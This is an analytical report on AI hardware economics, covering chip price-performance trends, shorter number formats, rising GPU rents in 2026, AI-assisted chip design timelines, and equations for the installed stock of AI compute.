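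The batch size that balances reading and arithmetic is proportional to a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, and is about 280 for an H100 with two-byte parameters. That ratio grew 32.5% a year in the Nvidia data, so the number of requests a service must gather to keep a chip busy has been doubling about every two and a half years. A popular chatbot may have that many users waiting, but a company that runs a few fast copies for its own research does not, so it gains much less from each new generation than the speed figures suggest. At the Nvidia study's rates, a dollar would buy about twice as many copies after ten years if memory bandwidth were the only limit, and about 31 times as many if arithmetic were the only limit.

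By contrast, recent evidence shows that peak speed understated the growth in what chips could do for AI agents over one year. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of chips' inference performance that, according to its *AI chips* page, also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that the capacity for "agentic" inference, in which an AI system works through many steps on its own, grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures are totals for all the chips sold, not gains per dollar. Faster links between chips may explain part of the difference, since the Nvidia study's trends cover individual chips and leave out the links.

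Another approach is to measure the final cost directly. Tom's Hardware describes InferenceMax, a benchmark that estimates the total cost of owning and running hardware in dollars per million tokens. This figure includes the server and electricity, and it reflects the memory bottleneck. But like the token prices Forethought used, it combines hardware and software gains.

### How much comes from shorter numbers

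Computers can store a number in more or fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, while a four-bit number can take only 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take up less memory and need simpler circuits. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed. AI models work well enough at lower precision that, as Epoch AI notes, developers have moved steadily to shorter formats on hardware designed for them.

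Zheng and colleagues measured how much shorter number formats contribute to falling prices. For data-centre GPUs in Epoch AI's hardware database, they calculated the price per unit of computing speed, first at 16-bit precision and then in the shortest format each chip's tensor cores support. The price fell about 30% a year at 16-bit precision and about 41% a year in the shortest format, so computing per dollar rose about 43% and 69% a year, respectively.

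Dividing 1.69 by 1.43 gives 1.18, so shorter number formats added about 18% a year on top of other improvements. That is one extra doubling about every four years. This matches the history of Nvidia's chips, which gained 16-bit hardware in 2016 and four-bit floating-point hardware in 2024, halving the format length twice in eight years.

Four-bit numbers can be halved in length only twice more, to two bits and then to one. These halvings could make chips at most about four times faster, and only if a model kept its abilities when each parameter could take just four values, or two. At the past pace, this source of gain would run out within about eight years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also call continued gains from shorter numbers implausible. They object to "Huang's law", Jensen Huang's claim about GPU progress, because it compares 16-bit speeds on old chips with four-bit speeds on new ones.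 They calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

Even the 30% annual price fall may be too fast to project into the future. Zheng and colleagues say their price trend uses the same chips as their energy trend, and those include the P100, which predates tensor cores. For 16-bit computing, they put the price per trillion operations per second at $92 for the V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores, and at $16 to $18 for the B200 of 2024. That is a fall of only about 21% or 22% a year.

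Epoch AI multiplies speed by bit width, which removes most of the effect of shorter formats, because a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. But the correction may be incomplete, because Nvidia's B300, the GPU in the GB300, runs about 3.1 times as fast on four-bit numbers as on eight-bit ones, instead of the usual two, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Its score would therefore be about 55% higher if calculated from its four-bit speed rather than its eight-bit speed. More than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025 went on the GB300, so the choice of format could noticeably affect the 49%.

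Shorter number formats also let a chip read a model from memory faster. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits but only 35 at four bits, so the chip can read it four times as fast. The batch size that balances arithmetic time and memory-reading time stays the same, because the bytes per parameter fall by the same factor as arithmetic speed rises. When the formats stop shrinking, AI services will lose a source of both faster arithmetic and faster memory reading.

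| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per dollar each year | Yearly price fall | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average dollar spent, 2023–2025, adjusted for bit width | 49% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, longer trend | AI chips | 37% | 27% | 2.2 |
| Rahman | Leading chips with their servers | 30% | 23% | 2.6 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed | 41% | 29% | 2.0 |
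| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same GPUs, memory bandwidth | 8% | 7% | 9.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, 16-bit speed | 43% | 30% | 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Data-centre GPUs, shortest format | 69% | 41% | 1.3 |

Forecasters who combine one of these rates with an estimate of compute per copy need to use the same number format for both. If the hardware total already counts four-bit operations, lowering compute per copy to account for the switch to four bits would count the same gain twice.

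### Rents rose while the chips improved

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour. The H100 became more expensive to rent in 2026, although an older chip should get cheaper as better ones arrive. The Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), using data from the price tracker Silicon Data, puts the H100's rent at just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in early August. The newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

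Rents began to rise in the spring. H100 and B200 rents had first dropped to about 23% below their January level before recovering, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which cites figures from the trading platform Ornn. On 7 September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour to rent, 22% more than a month earlier, according to Ornn data reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

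The size of the increase in rental prices depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual transactions at $2.74 an hour in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200 since January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 54% and 143% from the same source, but these may be measured against a depreciation schedule, because Asianet Newsable reports 143% as the largest gap between actual rents and what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years.

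The evidence for 2025 is less direct. Epoch AI's figure for the H100's purchase price fell by about 7% from 2024 to 2025, as expected for an ageing chip, but rental prices may have changed differently.

In 2026, moving to a newer chip did not offset the increase in rental prices. At Silicon Data's prices, a dollar bought about half an hour on an H100 in January. In August it bought about 11 minutes on a B200, which is 2.25 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. A renter who switched therefore got about a fifth less computing per dollar.

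This can happen because rents depend on how much computing people want and how much is available that month. Chipmakers cannot quickly increase supply, so when demand jumps, customers bid up the price of existing chips. 정 reports that companies unable to get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or of their successor, Rubin, have been turning to the H100. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), summarizing research by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, reports that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

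*Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests that GPU rents may be rising because models have become more efficient. When models do more with the same hardware, more tasks become worth paying for, and the added demand can exceed what the efficiency gain saves. Economists call this the Jevons effect. This explanation is plausible, but rising rents alone cannot confirm it, since a shortage of new chips or data-centre power would also raise them.

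A shortage can push up purchase prices too. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that the price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, rose from about $8,565 at its March 2025 launch to $16,000. The chip is no faster, so a dollar spent on it buys a little over half as much computing. The data in Epoch AI's study would not show a change like this, because they end in 2025 and include only one price for nearly every chip.

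Higher rents reduce the number of AI copies that a fixed budget can run and shift capacity towards whoever can pay most. The world can still run as many copies at once, because higher rents do not remove any chips from data centres. A forecast of how many copies a start-up can run next year should therefore begin with current rents. For a forecast decades ahead, the long-run trend in purchase prices is a better guide, because chipmakers have time to add supply.

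## How long chips take to design, and what faster design changes

Computing per dollar rises mostly when buyers move to a new generation of chips, as they did with Blackwell. Its long-run growth rate depends on how often a new generation arrives and how much better it is than the last. Several companies now use AI to design chips faster, but design is only part of the time it takes to bring out a new chip. Even when new chips arrive sooner, computing per dollar does not always grow faster.

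### From first plan to volume production

In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write that bringing a new leading-edge chip to market takes 18 to 36 months and well over $400 million, even with hundreds of engineers. They cite no source for these figures, and they work at Verkor, which develops an AI system for designing chips and so benefits if the usual process looks slow. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an independent guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the rough scale, describing a multi-year process that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

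The end point of the 18 to 36 months is less clear. Krishna and colleagues first give the figure as the time to reach the market, and later in the same paper as the time to reach tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tape-out comes at least six months before the chip reaches the market. The design cycle is the time from the start of a chip's design to its tape-out.

Planners first set targets for speed, power and cost, and architects divide the chip into blocks. Engineers write the chip's logic as code that specifies where data moves on each tick of the clock. Usually only about 20% to 30% of this code is new, according to Wong and colleagues, and companies license or reuse the rest. Verification engineers check the code by simulating it with millions of random inputs and, for some parts, by mathematical proof. Layout software turns the logic into physical circuits, places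 them on the chip and wires them together.

After tape-out, fabrication takes three to four months. Silicon Forward's *Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing* gives 16 to 18 weeks, plus 8 to 12 weeks for packaging and testing. Silicon Forward is an anonymous website, so its figures need support from other sources, but they fit the dates for OpenAI's Jalapeño, the one recent chip whose dates are public.

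| Stage | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and architecture | Companies set targets and divide the chip into blocks | Part of the 18 to 36 months |
| Logic design and verification | Engineers write the logic and test it | Verification takes about half of project time |
| Layout and final checks | Engineers place and wire the circuits, then check timing, power and the factory's rules | Part of the 18 to 36 months |
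| Tape-out | The factory receives the design | A single date |
| Fabrication | The factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers | 3 to 4 months |
| Packaging and testing | Suppliers cut the wafers, join the chips to memory and test them | 2 to 3 months |
| Corrections | Engineers fix faults and order a new version | Months for each version |
| Ramp-up | Suppliers raise output | About a year for Jalapeño |

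The stages overlap. Programmers start writing the chip's software before the layout is finished, and engineers who find a fault during layout may have to go back and change the logic.

Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's effort. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, puts it at roughly half of project time. Verification takes this long because nobody can patch a finished chip. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that the masks for a 2-nanometre chip, the patterned plates that a factory uses to print circuits, cost over $30 million.

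Even so, most first versions fail. Harry Foster of Siemens says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that historically about 30% of projects got a correct, manufacturable chip on the first attempt, before the share fell to 24% and then 14%. It was 5% in the latest survey, Siemens reports in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). A complete second version needs new masks and another pass through the factory, which takes about half a year based on the durations above. Preventing one repeat would save about as much time as cutting a 24-month design cycle by a quarter.

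Siemens warns against reading its results as independent causal claims, and the falling success rate does not show that AI tools are failing. Chips are also getting harder to design. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and designers' productivity about 20%. At those rates, the work needed to design a leading chip grows 25% a year (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25) and doubles in about three years. Some of the help from AI will therefore only keep schedules from getting longer.

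### How Nvidia moved to yearly releases

Nvidia introduces a new generation of its main data-centre chips about every two years. The V100 came out in 2017, the A100 in 2020, the H100 in 2022, the B200 in 2024 and Rubin in 2026. The interval between releases has recently fallen to about a year because Nvidia also released the B300, an improved version of the B200 from the same Blackwell generation, in 2025.

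A company can release chips more often without designing any of them faster, by running several projects at once:

designs in progress = design cycle / release interval

A company that wants to release a new chip every 12 months needs three projects under way at once if each design takes 36 months, but only one if each takes nine. It could use the freed capacity to release chips more often or design more kinds of chip, or it could just run fewer projects. Nvidia's projects overlap. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis date Rubin's tape-out to October 2025, when Nvidia was selling the B300 in large numbers. Rubin systems began to reach customers about ten months later.

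### OpenAI's nine-month design

The best-known case of fast AI-assisted design is Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and believes this is the fastest development ever of an advanced, high-performance chip of this kind. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025.

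The nine-month and 16-month figures have different starting points. Nine months before the tape-out is February 2025, when the team had existed for more than half a year and, according to Shan and colleagues, design work had already started. A forecaster who compares Jalapeño with the usual 18 to 36 months also needs to know what starting point that range uses. Compared with an 18-month project, nine months saves half the time and 16 months saves about a tenth.

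OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring possible implementations, shortening the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and improving the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI made one type of arithmetic block 8% smaller and the matrix engine, which does most of the computation in a language model, 10% smaller. About 11% more of these smaller engines fit in the same area. Even if matrix engines filled the whole chip, the gain would equal about four months of progress at the long-run rate of 37% a year.

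Nobody has designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so the time saved by AI is unknown. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom contributed years of experience in turning designs into silicon. Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer, but Shan and colleagues say their programmes have yet to succeed.

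The fast design does not seem to have produced a poor chip. In tests on open models, Jalapeño generated about as many tokens per dollar as Rubin. OpenAI supplied the numbers, although SemiAnalysis staff watched the runs in the lab. The tests used single requests instead of the long, many-step tasks that agents do. The result is partly due to Broadcom's profit margin, which is lower than Nvidia's.

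By late August 2026, nine months after tape-out, OpenAI had been testing working chips for three months. Fabrication and packaging had therefore taken about six months, in line with Silicon Forward's total of 24 to 28 weeks. A corrected second version was in the factory. The summary line of OpenAI's June announcement gives nine months for "design to production", but in August the company was still qualifying the chip for production. It plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026. Shan and colleagues expect output to rise gradually through 2027, with most of it at the end of the year.

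On those dates, the time from the start of design in February 2025 to large-scale output in late 2027 is about 34 months, and design took nine of them. If OpenAI's models had finished the design in a day, most of the chips would still have arrived about two years after that.

### One task done overnight

Nvidia reports a larger speedup on a much narrower task. Chip designers assemble logic from a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple operations. Each time Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 of these cells. This used to take eight engineers about ten months. NVCell, a program that learns by trial and error, now does it overnight on one GPU (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*). Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, told a conference audience that the results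 were better than human designs, according to Computer Weekly (2026).

This does not take ten months off the schedule of a new GPU, because other engineers work on other parts of the chip during those months. It is also a small share of the labour. If 300 engineers work on the project for 24 months, 80 person-months is about 1% of the 7,200 total.

Krishna and colleagues refer to the general rule behind this, Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k, and the steps follow one another, then:

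new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / k

Suppose verification takes half of a 24-month design cycle and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The cycle would then take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 times as long, or about 13 months. Even if everything else took no time, verification would still take 12 months. A company cannot cut the cycle to nine months unless it also speeds up verification or does more of it alongside other work.

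Dally calls verification the "really long pole", meaning the step that most holds up the schedule. Nvidia uses AI for some of it, but Tom's Hardware reports that the company still has to emulate its designs and run physical experiments to check that they work. Nvidia also trained language models on its internal design documents. The models answer junior engineers' questions and route bug reports to the right people, which saves senior staff time, but they don't take over the design. Dally would like to ask for a new GPU, go skiing for a couple of days and come back to a finished one, but he told the same audience that this is a long way off.

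### What AI agents have designed so far

Verkor's Design Conductor covers a much larger part of the process. In a test Krishna and colleagues published in March 2026, the system received a 219-word description of a simple processor and worked for 12 hours without human help. It wrote the logic, built tests, compared the processor's behaviour with that of a standard simulator, fixed the faults and produced a complete layout. The processor reached 1.48 GHz in the final timing analysis, short of the 1.6 GHz target in the instructions, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011.

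Verkor never manufactured the processor. The layout used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, which no factory runs. The system also made mistakes that an experienced designer would avoid. It once concluded that fewer lines of code would make the circuit faster, although lines of hardware code describe circuits that operate at the same time. It corrected such errors only after receiving measurements from the layout tools. Without an explicit target for instructions per clock cycle, it sometimes produced a much slower processor.

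Some people in the industry objected that the models' training data may have contained similar open-source processors. Krishna and colleagues call the objection specious, but their second test, in May 2026, is stronger evidence against it. Design Conductor 2.0 spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for a memory-compression method that Google had announced only that March. As far as Krishna and colleagues know, no hardware for that method existed, so the agent had no finished design to copy.

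Design Conductor 2.0 fitted the accelerator to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the full test covered a small language model with only 64 tokens of text. The design would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimetres on an older 16-nanometre process, less than a hundredth of the area of Jalapeño's main die. Human review was the main bottleneck, and a large GPU would need far more of it, so the result only weakly supports Verkor's forecast that teams will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months.

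In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could improve an existing design, an open-source processor that university teams had refined for more than a decade. The agents proposed changes, wrote them into the logic and tested them, with no human involvement and no access to the scoring system. After less than a month, the processor was 2.34 times as fast but 33% larger. It did 85% more work per clock cycle, and its clock ran 27% faster.

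Those figures come from simulation on FPGAs and from an estimate for a 130-nanometre process, a technology more than two decades old. When Cui and colleagues ran the design through software for a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest path was about 14% longer than the original's. Dividing 1.85 by 1.14 gives a speed gain of about 1.6 instead of 2.34. The processor was also 21% larger on that process, so speed per unit of chip area rose by only about a third. Speed per area matters more than speed alone for the cost of computing, because a larger chip uses more of an expensive wafer.

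Secrecy helps to explain the gap. Factories share the details of modern processes only under confidentiality agreements, so Cui and colleagues could not show them to the agents. A chipmaker with its own models could avoid this problem. Testing also slows the work. It took up most of each 41-hour round, and simulation times doubled as the processor grew. The "less than a month" figure also leaves out the many months Cui and colleagues spent building the system.

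AI agents remain behind human engineers at chip layout in the one industrial comparison available. In *Evaluating AI Agents for Industrial-Level Chip Floorplanning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to position 99 large blocks in an L-shaped area and scored the results from 0 to 100, mainly for wiring congestion and signal timing. An earlier layout by human engineers scored 91.88. Nova-SI, a specialised system that Li and colleagues built, averaged 57.97, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra averaged 31.17, though Astra's best attempt beat six of Nova-SI's eight attempts. The test covers a single design, which was available to Li and colleagues while they developed Nova-SI, and it stops well before the final checks for manufacture.

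How engineers set up an AI agent's work can greatly affect how fast the resulting chip designs run. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had agents describe a computation in a higher-level language. Software then generated the detailed logic, and the agents refined it. Across 11 tasks on FPGAs, these designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as designs in which the agents wrote the detailed logic directly.

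*From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes the AI Hardware Design League, a student competition in AI-assisted chip design whose organisers submitted 11 designs for fabrication on a 130-nanometre process. Students produced two, and mentors and professional engineers completed the other nine. The students used a language model to write and revise the logic, while conventional software checked whether each revision was acceptable. The organisers state that no language model designed a correct chip on its own.

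These experiments show that agents can now do weeks of engineering work on small processors and isolated blocks. None of the experiments produced a manufactured AI chip. Jalapeño is a manufactured AI chip, but a large human team worked on it.

### Converting gains per generation into yearly growth

If each generation offers G times as much computing per dollar as the one before, and generations arrive T years apart, then:

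yearly growth factor = G^(1/T)

A 2.5-fold gain every two years is 2.5^(1/2), or 1.58 times a year. In the prices that Zheng and colleagues collected, computing per dollar for 16-bit arithmetic rose about 5.4-fold between Nvidia's V100 of 2017 and its B200 of 2024. That rise took three generations, so each offered on average about 1.76 times as much computing per dollar as the one before. With 2.3 years between generations, that is 1.27 times a year.

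Halving the interval doubles the growth rate only if every release keeps its full gain. When a company shortens the interval from T to t, growth speeds up only if the new gain per release is larger than

G^(t/T)

If a company used to deliver a 2.5-fold improvement every two years and now releases every year, each release must deliver a 1.58-fold improvement to match the old pace. If it releases every nine months, each must deliver a 1.41-fold improvement.

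| Release interval | Gain per release | Yearly growth | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 times | 1.58 times | About 98 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | About 9,500 times |
| 1 year | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | About 360 times |
| 1 year | 1.58 times | 1.58 times | About 98 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | About 29 times |

The 9,500-fold case is an arithmetic result that is implausible as a forecast, because every year for a decade designers would have to find improvements that took two years at the earlier pace.

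Nvidia's in-between releases have so far delivered only a small part of a full generation's gain, at least in peak speed. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and Epoch AI's measure of computing per dollar barely rose during the H200's main sales period or once the B300 led spending. The upgrades improve actual workloads more than these measures show, because the H200 has faster memory and the B300 is especially quick on four-bit numbers. But a forecaster who assumes that each yearly release brings a full generation's gain will overestimate growth by a wide margin.

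### A single jump or lasting faster growth

A new chip is partly out of date when it goes on sale, because its designers had to settle its main features long before. If the design cycle shrinks from 24 months to nine, the chip can include 15 months of newer ideas. At 37% growth a year, those 15 months are worth

1.37^(15/12) = 1.48

so buyers get about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as they otherwise would have at that date. In later years they stay 1.5 times ahead, but the lead does not grow. After ten years at 37%, computing per dollar would be about 35 times today's level instead of 23 times. If the yearly rate itself rose to 58%, it would be about 98 times.

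The jump also cannot be repeated many times. Once the design cycle is nine months long, eliminating it brings forward only nine more months of progress, a factor of 1.27. Even the 1.5 is probably too high for the world as a whole, because it assumes that every company shortens its cycle by the same amount and that all progress comes from ideas designers could have used sooner. Some progress comes from new manufacturing processes and types of memory, which a fast design team still has to wait for.

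Faster design can sometimes raise the growth rate. If designers need to measure one chip before they can improve the next, a shorter cycle gives them more rounds of learning per decade. If a shortage of engineers limits how many ideas a company can try, AI could help it find larger gains for each generation. The higher growth lasts only as long as designers keep finding those gains. AI copies could also speed up the design of the hardware they run on, which would allow more copies to run and speed up design further.

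Cheaper design has little effect on the price of a popular chip. A design cost of $400 million spread over a million chips is $400 each, less than 2% of the $26,000 that Epoch AI gives for an H100 in 2025. If only 10,000 chips are made, the design cost is $40,000 each, more than the price of an H100. Low design costs would therefore matter most for specialised chips with few buyers. Such a chip could run one type of model more cheaply than a general-purpose GPU, but its owner would lose that advantage if developers moved to a different type.

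### Delays that design tools leave in place

Fabrication and packaging take about half a year from tape-out. If designers need measurements from each chip before they can design the next, generations cannot be much less than six months apart, even if the design work is instant. Simulation avoids some of the wait. OpenAI's simulator predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5% of the measured value, but the company still sent a corrected version to the factory after testing the first.

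Chip designers also depend on the factory's schedule for new process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology such as "3 nanometre". The main dies of Jalapeño and Rubin use the same 3-nanometre node. A company that releases a chip every year has to make several in a row on one node and improve each through better architecture, packaging or memory. Developing a node takes years of physical experiments on materials and equipment, and chip-design software does not replace those experiments.

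How quickly production ramps up depends on suppliers. Wong and colleagues write that companies have to forecast their needs for wafers, memory and packaging early in a project to secure capacity. If those suppliers are fully booked, a design that is ready three months early has to wait. A better design can still get more computing out of each wafer, but increasing the number of wafers requires new factories, which take years to build and have to be paid for long before the chips exist.

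## From chip prices to the amount of hardware installed

A better chip allows more AI copies only after somebody has bought, installed and powered it. If purchases stopped, the installed stock would shrink as old chips wore out, no matter how cheap new ones became. So the number of copies the world can run depends on total spending as well as on what each dollar buys. Between 2023 and 2025, spending grew faster than computing per dollar.

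### Spending and prices since 2023

The computing power sold in a year equals the money spent on chips times the computing power each dollar buys. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $39 billion spent on AI chips in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars.

| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in computing per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
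| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | 5.0 times | 2.35 times | 11.8 times |

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, so the growth can be split between them:

share due to spending = ln(5.0) / ln(11.8) = 65%

Spending accounts for about 84% of the growth from 2023 to 2024 but only 43% of the growth from 2024 to 2025, when buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The 84% is somewhat too high. The records behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* start in 2023 for Google and only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei, so part of the jump in spending comes from wider coverage. This effect is too small to reverse the two-year result.

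Company accounts show similar growth. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that the combined capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment) of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle has grown 70% a year since early 2023 and came close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so their budgets are a reasonable guide to the whole market. If capex grows 70% a year and computing per dollar grows at its long-run rate of 37%, spending accounts for 63% of the combined growth, close to the 65% in the chip data.

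Spending estimates for 2026 depend on what they include. If the 70% trend continued, the five companies would spend $770 billion, although Epoch AI notes that company statements and analysts point to slower growth. Lightwave's *Hyperscaler data center capex jumped 57% in 2025 as AI deployments accelerated* reports that the research firm Dell'Oro projects data-centre capex will pass $1 trillion.

### How large the stock is

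By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times as much as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running. If chips start work three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100 equivalents were in use, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But a chipmaker may record a sale before the data centre receives the hardware, so the delay between sale and use is uncertain. While sales are growing this fast, a delay of three months or more lowers the number of AI copies that can be run by a fifth or more.

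Dean's April 2025 forecast of 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 was close, although it contained two errors that nearly cancelled out. He started from too high an estimate for 2024 and expected the stock to roughly double during 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that it tripled.

Epoch AI reports that the computing power companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents.

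If the stock of chips tripled to 20 million in 2025, companies added about 13 million that year. If annual additions then grew 2.5-fold, companies would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of about 53 million. That is more than the 40 million that Dean forecast, but it is extrapolated from sales, so the number of chips in use would be lower.

### The stock equation

The same bookkeeping works for any year:

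K(t) = K(t − 1) − R(t) + I(t) × P(t)

Here K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, R(t) is the computing power of the chips retired during the year, I(t) is spending on chips, and P(t) is the computing power that a dollar buys. I(t) and P(t) have to cover the same costs. Epoch AI's chip prices leave out servers and buildings, which capex includes. Multiplying the five companies' capex by computing power per dollar of chips alone would give more than twice the computing power that the whole world bought in 2025.

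Suppose every chip works for five years and computing per dollar rises 37% a year. The installed stock then consists of the last five years' purchases. Older purchases contribute less computing power than the latest year's, because each dollar bought less at the time and, if spending was growing, buyers also spent less.

| Year of purchase | Flat spending | Spending grows 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
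| Latest year | 100 | 100 |
| One year earlier | 73 | 49 |
| Two years earlier | 53 | 24 |
| Three years earlier | 39 | 12 |
| Four years earlier | 28 | 6 |
| Stock | About 290 | About 190 |

If spending is flat, the amount of hardware bought each year grows by a factor of 1.37, and the installed stock is about 2.9 times the latest year's purchases. If spending grows 50% a year, purchases grow by a factor of 1.37 × 1.5 = 2.06 a year, and the stock is about 1.9 times the latest year's purchases. In 2025, when growth was even faster, the stock was about 1.5 times that year's sales.

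The stock in the example also depends on how long chips last. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at between three and six years. Doubling the life from three years to six raises the stock by 39% if spending is flat, but by only 12% if spending grows 50% a year, because recent purchases then make up most of the total. Epoch AI can therefore leave retirements out of its sales database for now, but it could not do so after several years of flat spending.

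Companies often stop using chips to train the most advanced models well before the chips wear out. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the last such model trained on a leading chip typically appeared 3.9 years after the chip's release. The chip can then be used for inference for the rest of its life. Whether the owner keeps it depends on how much revenue is left after paying for electricity and space, so the rise in H100 rents during 2026 is a reason to expect chips to stay in use longer than the usual accounting schedules assume.

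### What happens when spending stops growing

The stock keeps growing even when spending is flat. Each year's purchases are larger than those they replace, because a dollar buys more than it did five years before. Suppose spending has been growing 50% a year and then stays level. In the five-year example, the stock had been growing 106% a year. Its growth falls to 69% in the first flat year, then to 55%, 47%, 42% and 37% in the next four. Over those five years, the stock still grows about 7.5-fold.

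From then on, every part of the stock is 37% larger than the matching part a year earlier, so the whole stock grows 37% a year. In general, if both rates are steady:

growth factor of the stock = growth factor of spending × growth factor of computing per dollar

A longer chip life makes the stock larger but leaves this growth rate unchanged.

Spending growth is the most important input to a forecast of two or three years, but over decades spending cannot grow much faster than the economy. Epoch AI estimates that AI capex will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The next table shows what different rates of spending growth imply after ten years, assuming computing per dollar keeps rising 37% a year.

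| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth of the stock | Stock after ten years | Spending after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 23 times | Unchanged |
| 3% | 41% | 31 times | 1.3 times |
| 23% | 69% | 185 times | 7.9 times |
| 50% | 106% | 1,340 times | 58 times |
| 70% | 133% | 4,700 times | 202 times |

In the 50% row, AI capex would grow from about 1% of today's world output to more than half of it. In the 70% row, it would exceed all of today's output. Neither could happen unless AI made the economy grow much faster, and anyone whose forecast relies on either row has to explain how AI would do that.

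The price-performance estimate therefore becomes more important as the forecast gets longer. If spending stays flat, 25 years of 37% annual improvement would increase the stock of hardware about 2,600-fold, while 49% would increase it about 21,000-fold. Physical limits on chips may prevent either increase.

### Whether cheaper computing raises total spending

So far spending has been an assumption, but it may itself depend on price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If computing per dollar rises by a factor g, then:

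- purchases of computing power grow by g^ε
- total spending grows by g^(ε − 1)

With g = 1.37 and ε = 1.5, a year of falling chip prices leads buyers to purchase 60% more computing power and spend 17% more. At ε = 1, they purchase 37% more and spend the same amount. At ε = 0.5, they purchase 17% more and spend 15% less. Moravec's history of AI research gives an example of falling spending. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, cheaper computers mostly led to smaller budgets per project.

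The recent boom does not reveal the value of ε. From the first quarter of 2023 to the second quarter of 2024, computing per dollar barely changed, yet quarterly spending on chips rose sevenfold. Over the next six quarters, computing per dollar more than doubled, and spending rose only 2.2-fold. If lower prices had been the main reason for the boom, spending should have risen more in the second period. Better models and new products probably mattered more, and shortages limited what buyers could spend in both periods.

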